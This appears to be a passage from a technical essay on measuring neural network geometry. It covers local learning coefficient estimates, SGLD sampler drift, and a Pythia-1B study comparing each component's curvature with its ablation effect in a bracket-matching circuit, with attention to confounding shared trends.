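The random starting weights can also determine which solution a network reaches, so researchers need several seeds to separate the usual pattern from what happened in one run. Elhage and colleagues warn that the two-dimensional version is unusually hard to optimize. To get clean results, they trained each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. A low rate of textbook transitions is therefore not surprising when a researcher counts every seed. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) recommends reporting how often a transition occurs across seeds instead of relying on single runs.

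Twenty seeds give only a rough rate of clean jumps. If five of them had one, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 11% to 47%, and the finding that the estimate is higher at the jump would rest on only five runs.

Timing is also a problem for that finding, because the jump comes late in training, whereas the randomly chosen points are spread over the whole run. If the estimate drifts upward, it will be higher at almost any late point than at a typical random one, whether or not anything happens there. The drift that the researcher considers unrelated to circuits could therefore produce the apparent response to the jump.

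The seeds without a clean jump offer a better comparison. They have the same sparsity, loss function and number of training steps, and a researcher can give them the same sampler settings. For each jump, the researcher could measure how much the estimate changes over a short window, then compare that with the change over the same steps in runs that did not jump. A rise only in the runs that jumped would be good evidence that the estimate responds to the jump, while a similar rise in both groups would suggest a shared drift. The researcher would still need to check the arrows in the control runs, because a run without a clean jump could have reorganised more gradually.

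Researchers should fix the rule for identifying a jump before they look at the LLC curve. Lakkapragada extended the free-energy test from grokking to the times between transitions in 60 toy models of superposition. The fitted line sloped upward when the method for detecting transitions smoothed the loss curve first, but downward with a cruder method that did not smooth it. Lakkapragada called the experiment inconclusive.

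One forum study of a tiny network can be a counterexample to the claim that more drift always means more circuit formation. It can't show how much of the drift in a language model has other causes, because a transformer has many components, trains on far more varied data and may have a very different balance of slope and curvature. The sparsity result would be a stronger counterexample if it held when the two sparsities were compared at the same loss scale and stage of training, with many seeds for each.

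## Pythia-1B: a circuit's signal and a trend shared by the whole model

Results from toy networks, where researchers can inspect every weight, may not carry over to language models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They used interventions to find the circuit it uses to match brackets, then measured the loss landscape around each part of the model throughout training.

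In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B from one training run of 143,000 steps. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one feed-forward block (MLP), for a total of 144 components.

### A circuit found without geometry

In the task, the model reads strings of nested brackets of four types and has to predict the next closing bracket. The correct answer always matches the most recent bracket still open, so a short program that keeps a stack of open brackets can solve the task. At the end of training, Pythia-1B ranks the correct closing bracket first at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. When only the four closing brackets are compared, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

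Ji and colleagues set each component's output to zero, one at a time, then restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of the original model's preference for the correct bracket. They assigned roles to 26 components using attention patterns, probes and more targeted interventions. Some encode the current token, some update the stack, some read off the required bracket type, and the rest turn that type into a prediction.

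To test these roles, they fitted 24 directions that encode the stack and removed them from the outputs of the eight components that write it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing 24 random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. When they removed three answer-encoding directions from 15 components, accuracy fell to 39.3%.

The validated circuit is the one at the end of training, and its parts had changed roles by then. On strings with two bracket types, one head in layer 7 helped most at step 1,000, another at step 3,000 and a third at the end.

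### A loss with a minimum at every checkpoint

Ji and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the checkpoint's own predictions and those of the perturbed model. This makes every checkpoint an exact minimum of the loss, so the slope term disappears. They perturbed one component at a time, as in a weight-refined LLC.

The Hessian of this divergence is the Fisher information matrix. The paper calls half the sum of its eigenvalues the Fisher trace, A, which measures the component's total curvature. If every weight moves by a random amount with standard deviation r, the divergence rises by about r²A on average.

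If we write τ for the inverse temperature and 1/r² for the localization strength, summing the one-dimensional formula over all directions gives

q = ½ · Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ),

where each μ is one of the curvatures. When τr² is small, q is close to τr²A, so the estimate is the total curvature multiplied by a constant. When τr² is large, every direction with a curvature well above 1/(τr²) adds about one half, so the estimate becomes a count of constrained directions. The paper calls this the large-temperature count, but it means a large inverse temperature, which a physicist would call a low temperature.

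Because the formula depends only on the curvatures, Ji and colleagues could approximate the full spectrum for every component at every checkpoint and calculate q without a sampler. This removes errors caused by a sampler's step size and chain length.

### The unit of displacement

Ji and colleagues measured displacements relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix at the final checkpoint, so one unit is the same absolute change throughout training. For seven components, they also used the typical size at the current checkpoint, which makes one unit the same proportional change.

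| Component | Unit | Fisher trace at step 0 | Step 8,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0, layer 0 | final weight size | 0.167 | 0.026 | 0.054 |
| | current weight size | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.054 |
| MLP, layer 2 | final weight size | 2.80 | 0.204 | 0.506 |
| | current weight size | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.506 |
| Head 4, layer 7 | final weight size | 0.045 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| | current weight size | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.050 |
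| MLP, layer 11 | final weight size | 1.07 | 0.048 | 0.161 |
| | current weight size | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.161 |

(Layers and heads count from zero.)

From the start to the end of training, the Fisher trace fell for five of the seven components when measured in the fixed unit, but rose for six of the seven in the proportional unit. Both measurements use the same network and data, and the difference comes entirely from growth in the weights. If all the matrices in a component grow by the same factor, the two initial values differ by the square of that factor, so the first head's weights grew roughly fourfold.

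The proportional unit has one advantage, which is that scaling one matrix up and the next one down leaves the estimate unchanged. Ji and colleagues used the fixed unit for their main results and controlled for weight size by regression. The choice matters because the typical rank correlation between a component's trajectories under the two units was only 0.60.

### Where standard sampling goes

Ji and colleagues also defined a safe region in which the perturbed model makes nearly the same predictions. Within it, the divergence stays below 0.02 nats (the unit of the cross-entropy loss), accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and no matrix moves by more than half its typical weight size. Every random draw fell inside the region for 99.96% of the tested combinations of component and checkpoint with r = 0.025, but for only 52% with r = 0.2.

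They then checked whether SGLD stays in the region. At each of four checkpoints, they ran two chains for each of five components and two for the whole model, for a total of 48 chains per setting.

| Sampler settings | Median displacement, in typical weight sizes | Chains ending in the safe region | Median divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 |
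| γ = 100, nβ = 636, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 |
| γ = 0.012 to 0.1, nβ = 1.77 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 3.28 |
| γ = 10⁶, ε = 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 |

The noise causes nearly all of this movement. Each step adds variance ε to every weight, so after 160 steps at ε = 10⁻⁵ the standard deviation of the added noise is 0.04, about three times the size of a typical weight. The loss gradient is hundreds of times smaller than the noise at each step and hardly limits the spread. Keeping a chain's movement within about 5% of the typical weight size would require a γ of about 700,000, and the samples would then reflect only the penalty.

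The small gradient still had an effect, because it pushes in a consistent direction while the noise averages out. These chains used the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the checkpoint is not a minimum of that loss. At γ = 100, the chains reached parameters with a lower loss than the checkpoint, and the estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases.

Ji and colleagues estimated the whole-model coefficient at every checkpoint and found that, with the weakest penalty, it had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the checkpoint's loss. The perturbed models' loss was always around 9 or 10 nats, close to the 10.8 nats of random guessing among the model's 50,304 tokens. The estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss from this nearly constant value, so the estimate rises whenever the model improves. This accounts for most of the variation in the estimate over the whole run, but less than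 half of the variation after step 2,000.

Other studies of Pythia use RMSProp preconditioning, which Ji and colleagues did not test. Readers can still check such results roughly by dividing an estimate by nβ, which gives the average rise in loss. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and got estimates in the hundreds. An estimate of 100 means the sampled loss was on average 3.3 nats above the checkpoint's, so the perturbed models had lost much of what they had learned. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the changes in the estimate over training add up to about 58, or 2.7 nats at nβ = 21.7. Estimates this large must also reflect regions where the model no longer behaves as it did at the checkpoint.

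### Total curvature and ablation effects

To test whether a component's geometry changes with its function, Ji and colleagues compared each component's Fisher trace with its ablation effect, the divergence caused by setting its output to zero. They computed rank correlations over 148 checkpoints, excluding the six they had used to choose their settings.

Two quantities that both drift during training will correlate even if they are unrelated. Ji and colleagues therefore computed a partial correlation, regressing both quantities on the unmodified model's loss, the weight scale and the training step, then correlating the residuals. They also correlated the changes in the two quantities between adjacent checkpoints, with the same three controls.

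| What is compared | Median correlation over the 144 components |
|---|---|
| Fisher trace and the component's own ablation effect | 0.59 |
| The same, after the regression | 0.15 |
| Changes between adjacent checkpoints, after the regression | 0.51 |
| Changes, with the median ablation effect of all components instead | 0.50 |
| Changes, with a random other component's ablation effect instead | 0.26 |

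The fall from 0.59 to 0.15 means that loss, weight size and time can account for most of the link between the two curves. The correlation of 0.51 for changes is harder to explain by slow drift, which has little effect on differences between neighbouring checkpoints, and it was positive for 97% of the components. But a component's curvature followed the typical ablation effect in the model almost as closely as it followed the component's own, so something in each stretch of training must have moved curvature and ablation effects together throughout the network.

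Sharper predictions are one possible explanation for the shared trend. All components share a factor in the Fisher matrix that shrinks as the output probabilities approach 0 or 1, like q(1 − q) in a two-class problem. The Fisher traces do follow similar trajectories across components, with a median rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.47 for ablation effects. In the fixed unit, the traces fell by a median factor of 9.4 and then rose late in training.

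The closeness of 0.51 and 0.50 makes the shared part look slightly larger than it is. A median over 144 components is less noisy than one component's trajectory, so correlations with it tend to be higher. A random other component's trajectory is as noisy as the component's own, so 0.26 is the fairer comparison. For 82% of components, the correlation with their own ablation effect was higher than the median correlation with other components' effects. Some of the signal is therefore specific to the component, but much of it is shared.

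The correlation for changes was 0.49 among the 118 components outside the circuit and 0.56 among the 26 inside it, so a rise in one component's curvature is poor evidence that this component has joined the circuit. The circuit's formation could still explain the shared trend if it changed many components at once.

The same caution applies to evidence about whole models. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia checkpoints to a limited number of values and found how many values each checkpoint needed to keep the rise in loss below 0.5 nats. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of 0.98. The estimate is therefore somewhat related to the network's robustness, but both quantities rise with training time, and any two steady trends would give a high R². Correlating the changes between checkpoints would be a stricter test.

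### Whether the regression removes real signal

The regression could also hide a real relationship by removing part of the circuit's effect. When a bracket circuit forms, the model's loss on brackets falls, and a component may gain influence because its weights grow. Loss and weight scale would then be part of how the circuit affects the measurements.

For example, suppose a circuit's strength completely determines the loss. Suppose it also raises both curvature and ablation effect, each with independent noise of the same variance as the strength. The raw correlation between curvature and ablation effect is then 0.5. After regression on the loss, it is zero, even though the circuit's strength caused the correlation.

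Epidemiologists call this overadjustment bias. In *Not always towards the null*, Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) explain that adjusting for a variable on the path from cause to effect can weaken an association, exaggerate it or reverse it. In their simulated example, higher education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall, but by 13 points after adjustment for smoking. More educated people smoke less, which offsets most of the risk education adds in other ways, and the adjustment removes that offset. In Pythia-1B, the regression could have distorted the correlation in either direction.

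The partial correlation of 0.15 indicates whether curvature adds information beyond loss, weight size and time, which is useful to someone deciding whether to measure it. It does not show how much of the original correlation of 0.59 came from the mechanism. Adding the three controls one at a time would show which of them removes the correlation. For weight size, a better test would be to rescale the weights without changing the outputs, because this changes the suspected cause directly.

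Ji and colleagues did not include the learning rate as a control, but it would have added little to an analysis of the raw trajectories. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) describes Pythia's schedule as a warmup followed by a cosine decay, so after warmup each later checkpoint has a lower learning rate. In an analysis of ranks, the learning rate is then the training step in reverse order, and no regression on a single run can separate the two.

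### Changes that come from other layers

A component's curvature also depends on weights elsewhere in the model. Earlier layers supply the component's input, and changing a weight has a larger effect when the input it multiplies is larger. Later layers determine how much a change in the component's output alters the predictions.

Ji and colleagues separated these influences with hybrid models, which combine weights from two checkpoints. The checkpoints in each pair were mostly about 6,000 steps apart. They divided the weights into three groups, consisting of the component's own weights, those in earlier layers, and those in later layers along with a few remaining weights. Taking each group from either checkpoint gives eight models. They calculated the Fisher trace in all eight and averaged each group's effect over every order in which the groups could be swapped. These averages, called Shapley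 values, add up exactly to the total change in the trace between the two checkpoints.

Later layers accounted for 44% of the attributed change, earlier layers for 35%, and the component's own weights for 21%. From step 8,000 onward, when the traces were generally rising, the median share was 108% for earlier layers and −23% for the component's own weights, so changes in those weights alone would have lowered the trace. Normalization fixes the overall size of each component's input, so the late rise probably came from changes in the input's content.

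Even when the sampler perturbs only one head, the estimate for that head can rise because earlier layers have changed, so a rise does not show that the head itself changed. The hybrids also have a weakness, because layers from different checkpoints are not fully compatible, and the hybrids' loss changed by up to 0.2 nats.

### Stronger effects without more constraints

A component can gain influence without the data constraining more directions. Ji and colleagues describe a model whose output has mean sθ and variance 1, with θ = 1 at the checkpoint. The divergence is ½s²(θ − 1)², so the exact LLC is 1/2 for any positive s. Ablating the component by setting θ to zero has an effect of s²/2. If s rises from 1 to 10, this effect grows a hundredfold while the LLC stays the same.

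This growth changes the Fisher trace but not the count. The table compares this growth with a nearly flat direction becoming constrained, at τr² = 10⁶.

| Change in one direction's curvature | Contribution to the Fisher trace | Contribution to the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.0005 to 0.05 | 0.4995 to 0.5000 |
| 0.00000001 to 0.00001 | almost none | 0.005 to 0.45 |

In Pythia-1B, changes in the count had a partial correlation of 0.47 with changes in ablation effect for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues conclude that the circuit components mainly grew stronger along directions that were already constrained. Looking only for rises in the count would therefore miss much of the circuit's development.

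Across all components, the count was more specific than the trace. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and at 0.13 with the median effect. However, the count never levelled off as τr² increased. Each tenfold increase multiplied it by about four up to 10⁶, and by seven or eight beyond that, as it included more weakly constrained directions. The count therefore depends on the chosen resolution and does not appear to approach an exact LLC.

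The best match came from a much simpler measurement, the curvature of the divergence when a component's whole output grows or shrinks slightly. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with the component's own ablation effect and only 0.12 with the median effect. The two measurements are nearly the same, since ablation shrinks the same output to zero. But once Ji and colleagues controlled for this curvature, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining correlation with ablation (0.07 for changes).

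Ablating single components can also mislead. At step 32,000, removing all eight heads in layer 0 lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the drops from removing each head alone added up to only 0.08, partly because some removals raised the preference. Even the absolute sizes of the individual effects added up to only 0.46, so the heads could compensate for one another. By the end of training, removing all eight heads lowered the preference by 1.56, and the individual drops added up to 1.33. The summed absolute effects had roughly tripled, while the group had become less important. Changes in the heads' summed Fisher traces correlated with the individual effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03).

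### Beyond the quadratic approximation

The LLC is supposed to capture degeneracy that the Hessian misses, so Ji and colleagues measured how far the divergence departs from a parabola. If the divergence along one direction is ½μu² + cu⁴, its average over random displacements with standard deviation r is ½μr² + 3cr⁴. A cubic term would average to zero because positive and negative displacements are equally likely. The quartic term is therefore the first correction, and its ratio to the quadratic term is proportional to r².

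Inside the safe region, the median size of the correction was only 0.04% of the quadratic part at r = 0.025 and 0.65% at r = 0.1. At the resolutions tested, an LLC estimate restricted to this region would therefore depend almost entirely on ordinary curvatures.

Farther out, the correction grows to 9.8% at r = 0.4. If it kept growing with r², it would equal the quadratic part at about r = 1.2, well below the r = 2.96 that the SGLD chains reached under standard settings. Higher-order terms would also matter at that distance, so this is only a rough estimate of where the quadratic approximation fails.

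Estimates from the weakly localized chains correlated with the quartic coefficient but not with the Fisher trace (partial correlations of 0.50 and −0.07). The quartic coefficient had a weak negative correlation with ablation effect and, like the trace, followed a trend common to the whole model. The information these chains captured beyond curvature therefore did not identify the important components.

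Ji and colleagues trained a linear probe to read from the model's activations how far back the most recent open bracket was. Over training, the probe's accuracy had a median correlation of 0.75 with the components' SGLD estimates, so the estimates could easily have been mistaken for a sign of learning. The median correlation was 0.46 with the controls for loss, weight scale and time, and 0.02 for changes between adjacent checkpoints.

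### How far the result extends

Ji and colleagues tested one model on one synthetic task. The model comes from a single training run, so the shared trend could partly reflect that run's history. Biderman and colleagues also trained a second Pythia-1B on a version of the data with near-duplicates removed, which would be a convenient model to test next.

The correspondence was much weaker on natural text. At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation between components' estimated LLCs and their ablation effects was 0.64 on synthetic brackets but 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Among attention heads, the correlation on natural text was slightly negative. The natural text contained only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on natural text.

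These figures also depend on the unit of displacement. Perturbing every weight on the same absolute scale, with a standard deviation of 0.001, raised the correlations to 0.86 on synthetic brackets and 0.56 on natural text. This changed both the overall size of the perturbations and their distribution among the weights. Even so, changing the unit affected the correlations about as much as changing the text.

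### Measuring the volume directly

The local-volume estimator in Scherlis and Belrose's *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* also uses the divergence from the model's own predictions, so it works far from a minimum of the loss. It picks random directions from the checkpoint, searches along each for the distance at which the divergence reaches a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats, and combines these distances into a volume. Each search stops at the cutoff, so it can't drift to a broken network the way SGLD did in Pythia-1B.

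The result is the volume itself, not the rate at which it shrinks, so it depends directly on steepness, unlike the exact LLC. Strengthening an existing mechanism could therefore reduce the volume even if no new mechanism forms.

In Pythia-31M, a smaller model from the same family, the volume dropped rapidly at the start of training and then declined smoothly. It scaled as the cutoff raised to a power close to half the number of parameters, as it would at a minimum with no degeneracy. This is weak evidence that the network has no degeneracy, because the method would give the same exponent on any quadratic loss, even if most directions were flat. A randomly chosen line almost always has some component in a steep direction, so the distance along it is proportional to the square root of the cutoff.

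A smooth decline over training could also be a shared trend of the kind found in Pythia-1B. Scherlis and Belrose's experiment with image classifiers has a better control because it compares two networks at the same step. They trained one normally and gave the other an extra objective that made it perform badly on a separate set of images. The second network had the larger volume for much of training, but the smaller volume from about step 30,000, when its accuracy on new images was also falling behind. Training time alone can't explain this crossover, but a difference in weight size could. Matching the two networks' weight norms before measuring their volumes would test that.
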